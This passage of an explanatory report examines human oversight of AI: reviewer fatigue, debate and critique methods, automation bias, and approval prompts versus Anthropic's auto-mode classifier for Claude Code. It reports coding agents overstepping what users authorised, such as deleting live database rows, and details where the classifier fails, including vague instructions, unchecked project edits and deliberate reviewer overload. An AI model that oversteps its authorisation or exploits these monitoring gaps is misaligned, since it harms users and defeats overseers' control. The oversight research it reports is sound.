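The required precision also depends heavily on S. If a correct flag saved ten hours instead of one, a precision of 2.5% would be enough. In intensive care, a correct alarm might save a life, so the formula would justify a very large number of false ones. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, manufacturers deliberately set their alarms to produce many false positives.

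That reasoning works for a single alarm, but it may fail for thousands if each false alarm makes people less likely to act on the next true one. F should include this loss. Suppose reviewers will receive 90 more correct flags, each worth 60 minutes, and one more false alarm lowers their chance of acting on each by 0.1 percentage points. The expected loss is 90 × 60 × 0.001, or 5.4 minutes, which alone exceeds the five minutes assumed above. An organisation could easily leave this loss out, because nobody would notice so small a change in a reviewer's behaviour.

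Trębacz and colleagues put precision before recall for this reason. They argue that developers will bypass a slow or noisy tool, which then catches no mistakes. In practice, developers changed their code after about half of the system's comments. For the automated checks that OpenAI uses while training its coding models, they put recall first and try to catch as many mistakes as possible. False alarms matter less there because they don't take up developers' time.

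### What a stricter threshold misses

The simplest way to raise precision is to set a stricter threshold, at the cost of more misses. Suppose a stricter threshold in the 10,000-item example catches 70 of the 100 faults instead of 90, and flags 1% of the sound items instead of 5%. With checking and false alarms costing 10 and 5 minutes as before, the results are:

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
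|---|---|---|
| Faults flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Faults missed by the evaluator | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Precision | 15.4% | 41.4% |
| Net saving if a correct flag saves 1 hour | −49 hours | 34 hours |
| Net saving if a correct flag saves 10 hours | 761 hours | 664 hours |

The stricter threshold triples the misses. It is still the better choice if a missed fault takes an hour to fix later, but not if it takes ten.

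Applying the precision rule to the flags that the stricter threshold removes leads to the same conclusion. Only 20 of these 416 flags are correct, a precision of 4.8%. That is below the 23% needed when a correct flag saves one hour, but above the 2.5% needed when it saves ten. Checking only the average precision could mislead an organisation, because a set of flags can meet the required precision overall while including many low-scoring flags that are not worth reviewing.

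All these figures assume that reviewers open every flag. If they practised probability matching, they would open 15.4% of the flags at the original threshold and see about 14 faults. At the stricter threshold, they would open 41.4% and see about 29, twice as many, even though the evaluator had flagged fewer faults. Real reviewers probably fall between opening every flag and matching exactly, so the best threshold depends on how they respond to false alarms as well as on what a fault costs.

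A better evaluator can reduce false alarms without missing more faults. Drew and colleagues examined false alarms for a stopped heart and found that in 91% of them, at least one of the seven available electrical traces clearly showed a heartbeat. The monitor could have avoided these alarms by using every trace. In code review, earlier automated tools usually had access only to the lines that changed. When OpenAI let its code reviewer read the whole codebase and run programs, the system found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

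### Simulating reviewers who tire

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as an automated evaluator escalates more actions. The simulation used 125 actions that an AI coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or releasing a new version of a program. The evaluator gave each action a risk score, allowed those below a threshold and escalated the rest to the reviewer.

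The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C actions, where C is the reviewer's capacity. After that, reliability falls by 0.02 with each further action until it reaches 0.2. For the n-th action reviewed, it is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

For instance, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 90% chance of stopping a dangerous action that comes 30th, but only a 30% chance if it comes 60th.

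Escalating too little lets the evaluator's own misses through, while escalating too much wears out the reviewer. Turan tried every threshold for three capacities and recorded the share of dangerous actions that got through, whether the evaluator or the reviewer had let them pass:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
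|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, the reviewer stopped more dangerous actions when the evaluator escalated 64–72% of the actions than when it escalated all of them. The overall failure rates are high because Turan chose difficult actions and the evaluator was poor at judging them.

Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed curve, and no people were tested. The labels also rest on Turan's own judgement of which actions were dangerous. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one called 45 of the actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a flag is a false alarm or a useful warning.

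The order of review also matters. In the simulation, even a worn-out reviewer stops one dangerous action in five, whereas an action that the evaluator allows goes ahead unchecked. Adding low-risk actions to the end of the queue could therefore only help. They do harm when they come before a dangerous action and use up the attention needed to catch it. A team that can wait until the end of the day could avoid this by reviewing the riskiest items first, but an agent that has paused for permission usually needs an answer immediately. Someone who wants a harmful item approved can also overload the reviewer deliberately.

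Zhang and colleagues' system, FALCON, uses a more detailed curve. Simulated reviewers improve briefly as they warm up, and their accuracy then falls slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again as it approaches a minimum. After the warm-up, accuracy on the n-th item is

minimum + (peak − minimum) / (1 + e^(k × (n − m)))

where m is the point at which accuracy is halfway between its peak and its minimum, and k sets how sharply it falls. In one example, a reviewer starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%.

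Turan tested different fixed thresholds, but FALCON learns when to escalate. It bases each decision on the item and on how many items the reviewer has already handled. It learns by trial and error to maximize the accuracy of the combined decisions while keeping the reviewer's share of the work within set limits. It can therefore skip the reviewer on an easy item and save their effort for a harder one, where it will be more useful.

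Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four collections of images, and on each it was more accurate on average than the four earlier methods. On one collection, they varied how fast the reviewer tired, and considering fatigue made little difference unless this happened quickly. When the reviewer's accuracy stayed high, FALCON's average across different divisions of the work was 79.6%, compared with 78.8% for the best earlier method. When the reviewer's accuracy fell rapidly, the figures were 72.4% and 67.4%.

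These tests also used simulated reviewers. The only human data on fatigue was the mammography curve, on which recall fell from 78% to 66%. Zhang and colleagues applied the same decline to a simulated reviewer of colon-tissue images, and FALCON again did better than the earlier methods. This shows that the system can handle a decline of a realistic size, but no one has tested it with human reviewers. The model also assumes that every item is equally tiring and that reviewers don't recover during a session.

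The mammography curve is much less steep than Turan's. The radiologists lost 12 percentage points over 100 readings, while Turan's reviewer loses as much in six actions once past capacity. If Turan's reviewer had a capacity of 25 and then declined at the radiologists' average rate, reliability would be 88% at the 125th action. Escalating all 125 actions would then let through about 5% of the dangerous ones, assuming they were spread evenly through the queue. Escalating fewer would be safer only if the evaluator itself missed a smaller share. People who approve an agent's commands may tire faster than radiologists reading mammograms, and they may make mistakes even when fresh. An organisation would therefore need to measure its own reviewers before using either curve to set a limit.

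## Using AI to help people check

AI systems increasingly take on work that is too long or too specialised for one person to judge unaided, even when well rested. Researchers have proposed several ways of using AI to help, which they call scalable oversight or amplified oversight. The methods differ in what a person has to read and decide, and so in how much time they take.

Suppose an AI system has read a 100-page lease of about 40,000 words and concluded that the tenant can leave in March without a penalty. Page 12 allows this with six months' notice. But a schedule on page 71 withdraws the right from any tenant that has sublet part of the building. This tenant has, so the AI's answer is wrong. At 252 words a minute, a reviewer would need about 2 hours and 40 minutes to read the whole lease.

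### Splitting the question

The reviewer can instead ask the AI smaller questions: which passages deal with leaving early, what each one requires, and whether the tenant has met those conditions. Checking each reply against a page of the lease takes a minute or two, and the reply about page 71 settles the question. But if the AI's first reply lists only page 12, the conclusion will be wrong even if all the later replies are correct. To find the omission, someone would have to search the other 99 pages.

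*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a training method called iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by splitting it up and giving the parts to copies of an AI system. The AI then learns to produce the combined answer in one step. The person can use copies of the improved AI to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The person spends their time showing how to split questions and combine the answers, and a second model learns to imitate this too.

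In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, learning to split questions took tens of thousands of examples, while learning the same tasks from correct answers took tens of millions. But the tasks were puzzles that split neatly. For instance, to find where a card ends up after 64 identical shuffles, you can ask where it is after 32, and then where a card in that position would be after 32 more. The experiments also used a hand-written program in place of a person. They therefore don't show whether people can split up a question about a lease.

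### Judging a debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue before a human judge, each trying to win. In the lease example, one system argues that the tenant can leave and quotes page 12. Its opponent quotes page 71. The first can still argue that the sublet doesn't count, but it can't deny what is written on page 71. The judge reads the two pages and both sides' statements. If each side has three turns of up to 100 words, the statements take less than two and a half minutes to read.

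A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument, with each side choosing the objection it thinks strongest. Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers as one example. Suppose an AI claims there are 78,498 primes below one million, and its opponent disputes this. The first AI must give a count for each half of the range, and the opponent picks the half it believes is wrong. They then halve that range in the same way. After at most 20 halvings, only one number remains. The judge checks whether that number is prime and whether the counts for the two halves add up at each step, but never has to count the primes.

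Written formally, let J(q, x, y) equal 1 if the judge accepts the first AI's statement x on question q after hearing the reply y. In a debate with one statement and one reply, the first AI can be sure of winning if

there is an x such that, for every y, J(q, x, y) = 1

In complexity theory, a judge with limited computing time can settle problems in the class NP by checking a proposed solution. The same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate between perfect players, provided the debate has enough alternating moves. PSPACE contains NP, and computer scientists believe it is much larger.

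This proof assumes that the debaters never miss a good argument and the judge never makes a mistake. With real debaters and human judges, the method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". That claim may fail if a dishonest debater uses obfuscated arguments (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024, citing Barnes and Christiano). For example, the debater could build a case from 40 cross-references in the lease, one of which it has misread. If the honest debater can't find the misreading, it has no short reply to offer the judge.

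Early experiments had conflicting results on whether debate helps human judges. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found no benefit from short debates about stories that judges had limited time to read. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when judges could not read the story at all, could question the debaters, and decided when to stop. Michael and colleagues attribute the different result to those changes, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

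A much larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. In the main debate experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group saw a single AI argue for one of the statements, which was false half the time, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

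The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but final accuracy was only 57.6%. Judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would also have improved, from 41.3% to about 50%. The percentages correspond to 92 judges, so the margin of error is about ten points, and 57.6% is not clearly better than a coin toss. The two groups also started at different levels, and their final scores were only nine points apart, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

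Accuracy rose to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined several judges' verdicts and gave more weight to the confident ones, though this takes several people's time for each item. Discussing the debate afterwards for 3 to 10 minutes added nothing. In the pooled data, judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges. An organisation could therefore accept the confident verdicts and give the other debates to more judges.

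### Reading a critique

In a critique, a second AI reads the lease and the answer, then lists possible faults in the answer. In one comment it might cite page 71. In others it might complain about the wording or mention a penalty clause that doesn't exist. The reviewer has to check each comment, which could take ten minutes if there are eight. A critique involves less back-and-forth than a debate, but nobody argues the other side, so the reviewer has to recognise the bad comments.

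In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to write comments pointing out flaws in summaries of long texts. Some of the summaries contained a flaw planted to mislead readers. Reviewers who saw the AI's comments found 45% of the planted flaws, compared with 27% for those who did not. The summaries' writers judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted reviewers', so the AI's comments did not noticeably increase the share of bad criticisms.

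Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the method to code with a model called CriticGPT. In one example, a program had to refuse to open any file outside the folder /safedir. It checked only that the file's path began with that name, so it would also have opened files in /safedir2. CriticGPT pointed out the mistake.

In a 2024 test, experienced programmers wrote more thorough reviews with CriticGPT's comments than without them, but CriticGPT's reviews alone were just as thorough as the combined ones. The programmers helped mainly by deleting some of its comments about trivial or imaginary problems. McAleese and colleagues note that they tested a representative group of paid reviewers, and that some people could surely have beaten the model.

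In another test, CriticGPT examined answers from ChatGPT's training data that a reviewer had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of that difference comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Even so, critiques could help people choose, with little effort, which approved items to review again.

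Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and current critics are probably better at finding faults, but people may not have become better at resisting a critic's influence. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four people, the narrower range could be due to chance. But if a shared critique pulls reviewers' opinions together, four reviewers provide less independent evidence than they seem to, as do LLM judges that make the same errors.

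### Ten conditions at Google DeepMind

In the DeepMind fact-checking study, routing by confidence left people with the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was lowest. Jain and colleagues then tested whether the same AI could help people check them, even though only 60.5% of its own verdicts on these sentences were right. They divided the participants into ten groups. One worked unaided, and eight saw different combinations of the AI's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The tenth saw a one-round debate, made up of an AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not.

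This table shows the average accuracy of individual participants in five of the groups:

| What participants saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | – | – | 68.7% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
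| Debate | – | – | 64.9% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Unaided accuracy is 69.3% in one of the study's charts but 67.3% in the statistical appendix, and the appendix figure fits the breakdown in the first row.

Only quoted evidence made people significantly more accurate than no help at all. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict pulled people towards that verdict, whether it was right or wrong. On the 60.5% of sentences where the AI was right, this raised accuracy by 14.7 points, and on the other 39.5% it lowered accuracy by about 16.5 points. The net effect was

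0.605 × 14.7 − 0.395 × 16.5 = 2.4 points

which is small enough to be chance. If the AI had been right on 95% of the sentences, the same tendency would have raised people's accuracy by 13 points. But in that case it would be better to accept the AI's verdicts and not ask people at all.

A reader who sees quoted evidence, such as a passage from a medical website, still has to judge whether it supports the sentence being checked. The AI's search can also find a useful page even if the AI then draws the wrong conclusion from it.

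Debate had the lowest accuracy of the ten conditions, but was not significantly worse than no help. Jain and colleagues point out that participants had twice as much text to read as in any other condition, and may have ignored it. Nobody had trained the model to argue for both sides, and the two sides could not reply to each other, unlike the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this form of debate than against debate in general.

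Offering more money did not solve the problem of misplaced trust. In another test, participants could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided participants.

The researchers then collected enough ratings to take a majority vote among people who had seen the quoted evidence. This majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unaided majority in the first round. With the AI deciding the other 1,638 sentences, overall accuracy was 91.3%, up from 89.3% with unaided human votes.

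Part of that two-point improvement probably came from practice. The unaided votes came from the first round, whereas the assisted round was open to people from all the earlier rounds. In a later round with more practised participants, unaided votes brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, even with fewer votes per sentence, so practice could account for about half the improvement.

The later round was also a fairer comparison, because the assisted and unaided groups worked at the same time. Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference, and combined accuracy with it was 90.5%. Individuals who also saw the verdict and confidence now did worse on the difficult sentences than those with no help (70.0% correct, compared with 74.1%). An organisation that tests an assistant on new reviewers should therefore repeat the test once those reviewers have gained experience.

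### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias means following a machine's verdict when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. More time to investigate might help people avoid it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes to research each of 48 questions online. The questions covered law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated which of two answers was right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and did their research. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

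GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants had an accuracy of 74% if they were given only its answer and 73% if they were also given its research questions. They would have done slightly better by accepting every answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, their research made them more confident in its answer. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as a sign that it was right. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

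The research had some value, since participants' confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. The AI's help was also mediocre. Experts thought only 39% of its research questions about the wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply to simple forms of help and provide little evidence about stronger ones, such as debates with several rounds.

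People can accept an AI agent's wrong answer because its steps look reasonable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to check answers that an agent had found by browsing the web, and many accepted wrong ones for this reason. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when a display summarised the agent's steps as a flowchart, and 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so some of that gap may come from differences in difficulty.

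The researchers built the second design into a full interface and tested it on 12 new people, who judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with it and 35 of 48 with the ordinary display. When they failed to notice a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary display. The new interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent claimed to have met. If the agent was mistaken, the tick was wrong too, but a hurried reader could take it for a separate check.

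People may also notice an error and not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, hardly more than the 17% after seeing correct output. A record of final decisions would therefore understate how many errors the experts had noticed.

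One remedy is to stop the AI from recommending an answer. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this with people who were reporting illegal online content under European law and had to choose the legal provision it violated. Some received an ordinary AI recommendation with an explanation. Others received "evaluative" help, in which the AI presents evidence for and against the possible answers. When the AI was wrong, the odds of choosing the right provision were 11 times higher with evaluative help than with a recommendation (95% confidence interval 4 to 28). An 11-fold increase in the odds would raise an accuracy of 20% to about 73%. The DeepMind results are consistent with this, since quoted evidence without a verdict was the only help that worked there.

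### When a pair does better than either alone

In most experiments, a person working with an AI has done worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Recchia and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. Working together tended to reduce accuracy on decisions but improve results when creating content. Pairs usually beat both the person and the AI alone when the person was the better of the two, but did worse than the AI when the AI was better. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall effect. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so if pairs still tend to do better only when the person is better than the AI, adding a person will improve on the AI's results less often.

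A simple calculation helps to explain this pattern. Let q be the AI's accuracy, k the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The pair beats the AI alone when

(1 − q) × k > q × s

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's errors. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the two together are more accurate than the AI alone as long as the reviewer changes fewer than 12.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right 99% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.5%. The experts in *EduPanel* objected to 44% of the AI's wrong ratings and 10% of its correct ones. Even if they had acted on every objection and corrected every wrong rating they objected to, they would have improved on the AI only if its accuracy was below about 81%.

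Routing gives people the items on which q is low. Without routing, Jain and colleagues found, even assisted people could not beat the AI.

A person and an AI can also outperform either one alone even if the person doesn't check the AI's work. Bowman and colleagues (2022) reported that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model could alone, which seemed promising for scalable oversight. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions and found that people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest among those who sent none. This suggests that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others.

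To see why this strategy works, suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 55%. A model that is right on 70% of every kind of question would score 70%. If the person answers the questions they know and uses the model's answers for the rest, the pair would score 82%, although nobody has checked the model on the questions the person couldn't answer. If the model improves to 98%, the pair would score 98.8%, and the person would add less than one point to the model's score, down from 12.

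The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants used this strategy, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. It also can't explain all of the original result. Bowman and colleagues included questions about long stories, which participants could not have known in advance, and on those questions Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any oversight method with how well people do when they only see the AI's answer.

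Even a reviewer who takes the AI's advice seriously can combine it badly with other evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna et al., 2026) models people who treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own when both rest on the same facts. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a positive blood test is nine times as common among the sick as among the healthy. A patient with a positive test then has a 50% chance of being ill. An AI that has seen the same test also reports 50%. A doctor who mistakes this for a second piece of evidence will count the test twice and arrive at 90%, which is less accurate than the 50% the doctor would have reached without the AI.

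In the model, whether AI assistance helps a person depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. If there is little overlap, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm and a better one helps. If nearly all the information is the same, either the person or the AI should decide alone. In all three cases, a sufficiently good AI does better without the person, unless people also learn to use its advice better. Amin and colleagues cite research by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which AI predictions worsened radiologists' diagnoses in some situations because the radiologists combined the predictions imperfectly with their own information.

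### Does AI help save reviewers' time?

In the DeepMind study, every form of help made people slower. Participants who saw quoted evidence rated 14.8 sentences an hour, or about four minutes each, in the round that produced the 91.3% result. At that rate, 5.5 ratings for each of the 280 sentences would take about 104 hours, compared with 61 at the unaided rate. This overstates the delay, because the unaided group also rated the easier sentences. The assisted votes produced 38 more correct verdicts, so each additional correct verdict would take a little over an hour of extra rating time if the evidence caused the whole gain. In the later, fairer comparison, the evidence group gained only about four correct verdicts.

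Human effort achieved less in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. The 106 participants each spent 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions, about 1,700 hours in total, and reached an accuracy slightly below GPT-4's own.

AI critiques have a better record. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, reviewers found 45% of the planted flaws with AI comments and 27% without them. They took about as long either way, apart from the time needed to write down the additional flaws, so they spent about 40% less time per flaw found. *ExCritique* (2026) describes a visual tool for examining many AI-written explanations at once. Its users found more faulty explanations than people with a basic tool in the same short period.

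Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface reduced the time per item. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to recognise a wrong answer, down from 271. Across all answers the average fell only from 233 seconds to 221, and with 12 participants even the larger difference could be due to chance. Faster checking would not be worthwhile if people also became more confident in the errors they missed.

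Having people train a system, instead of checking each item themselves, could save the most human time. Christiano and colleagues and Irving and colleagues both designed their methods to be used this way. In Irving and colleagues' method, a person judges debates during training, and the trained AI then answers questions without a debate. Because there might not be enough human time even for the training debates, they suggest training another model to predict the human verdicts and judge most of the debates.

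According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), some formal debate protocols need only a few human judgements to catch a false claim, because an efficient program does the rest of the checking. When people carry out the checks themselves, their mistakes make a false claim more likely to survive. Suppose a check lets a false claim through 20% of the time, and the person performs it incorrectly another 10% of the time. A false claim could then survive one check up to 30% of the time, but three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. A person who has begun to believe the claim may well repeat the same mistake in all three, in which case the checks are not independent.

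Having models judge the debates would remove most of the human work, but the evidence for doing so is mixed. Carro and colleagues tested eight language models as judges without giving them any prior beliefs. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. None of the other six changed significantly. These models had no special training in predicting human verdicts, so the study did not directly test Irving and colleagues' suggestion. Anyone who adopts that suggestion would need to keep showing some of the same debates to both people and the model to check whether their verdicts still agree.

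## Approving the actions of AI agents

A person supervising a coding agent often has to judge an action before it happens, while the agent waits, whereas a person checking an AI's answer can usually take a few minutes. Some of the agent's actions are irreversible, and some don't show up in the code that a reviewer later reads. For example, a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can delete a database or expose a password without changing the program.

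### The approval prompt

An approval prompt shows the user the text of a command the agent has proposed, and the command doesn't run until the user permits it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to show these prompts by default before running commands or changing files. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and the network. By default, it needed the user's approval to act outside the sandbox.

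Claude Code users rarely refuse its requests for permission to act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate at 93% in March, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August. These rates don't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Better evidence is that about 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with no prompts.

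Some prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the paper attributes the problem to prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A short command that starts a script looks routine whatever the script contains.

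Developers who check code carefully don't necessarily check actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not significant. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who had not (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long the developers had used agents.

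### Replacing the prompt with a classifier

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an option and began making it the default in August. A language model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, now decides on most actions that used to need a person's approval.

An agent can read and search files without a check. Its edits inside the project also skip the classifier, because developers can review and undo them with version control. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including shell commands. As Anthropic described it in March, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

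The automated evaluator works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. In Anthropic's test on its employees' ordinary work, this stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reasons at more length about the actions the first flags. Adding it reduced that rate to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

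In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For instance, asking an agent to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise it to overwrite the code's shared history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

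### One dangerous command per session

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic then had the classifier judge the same commands.

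The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, and the rest of this table follows from those counts:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier alone, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught fewer, probably because the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to recognise.

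If each session had 50 prompts, the testers would have answered about 8,800 prompts for each of the six extra dangerous commands they stopped. In ordinary work the number would be much higher, since most sessions presumably contain no such command.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits the evidence on tired reviewers, though people who stayed for long sessions may also have differed from the rest. But fatigue within the session can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, so shorter sessions alone would not have made them good reviewers. Turan's simulated reviewer, by contrast, was perfectly reliable when fresh.

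The testers probably did worse than developers at work would, because they were using a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. People tend to read more closely when their own database is at risk. Even so, a developer would have to block more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

The experiment may also have favored the classifier. The classifier is weakest on actions that seem to follow from the user's request, and a command inserted from outside may have nothing to do with that request. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment, and a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March reduces that concern, but it comes from different data and an earlier version of the classifier.

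Anthropic also sells the product and has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these weaknesses to explain entirely. It shows that the classifier is better than people who click through prompts, but the experiment did not test people who tried to review each command carefully.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's second comparison used real work from May and June 2026. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

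These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates for each mode, so the percentages alone don't show which mode had more harmful sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. The reported rates would then mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automatic ones. With equal flagging rates, auto mode would have had far fewer harmful sessions than manual mode.

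Users also chose their own mode, and those working on sensitive systems may have kept manual approval because more could go wrong. That would make manual review look worse than it is. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

### Tests and criticism from outside

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also asks for more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection, in which hostile text that an agent reads redirects it from the user's task. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

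The claim about prompt injection rests on an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against recent Claude models with no permission checks, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of the auto mode result.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode, before Anthropic strengthened it over the summer, on requests that left the scope or risk of the task unclear. Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of the 253 actions in the test were edits inside the project, which auto mode's classifier does not check. Of the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. The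 requests were deliberately ambiguous, so these are not rates for ordinary work. They suggest that the classifier is weakest when the user's instructions are vague, which fits Anthropic's own account of its misses.

A different problem is that the text of a command may not reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another the project's settings make the same command delete the source code as well.

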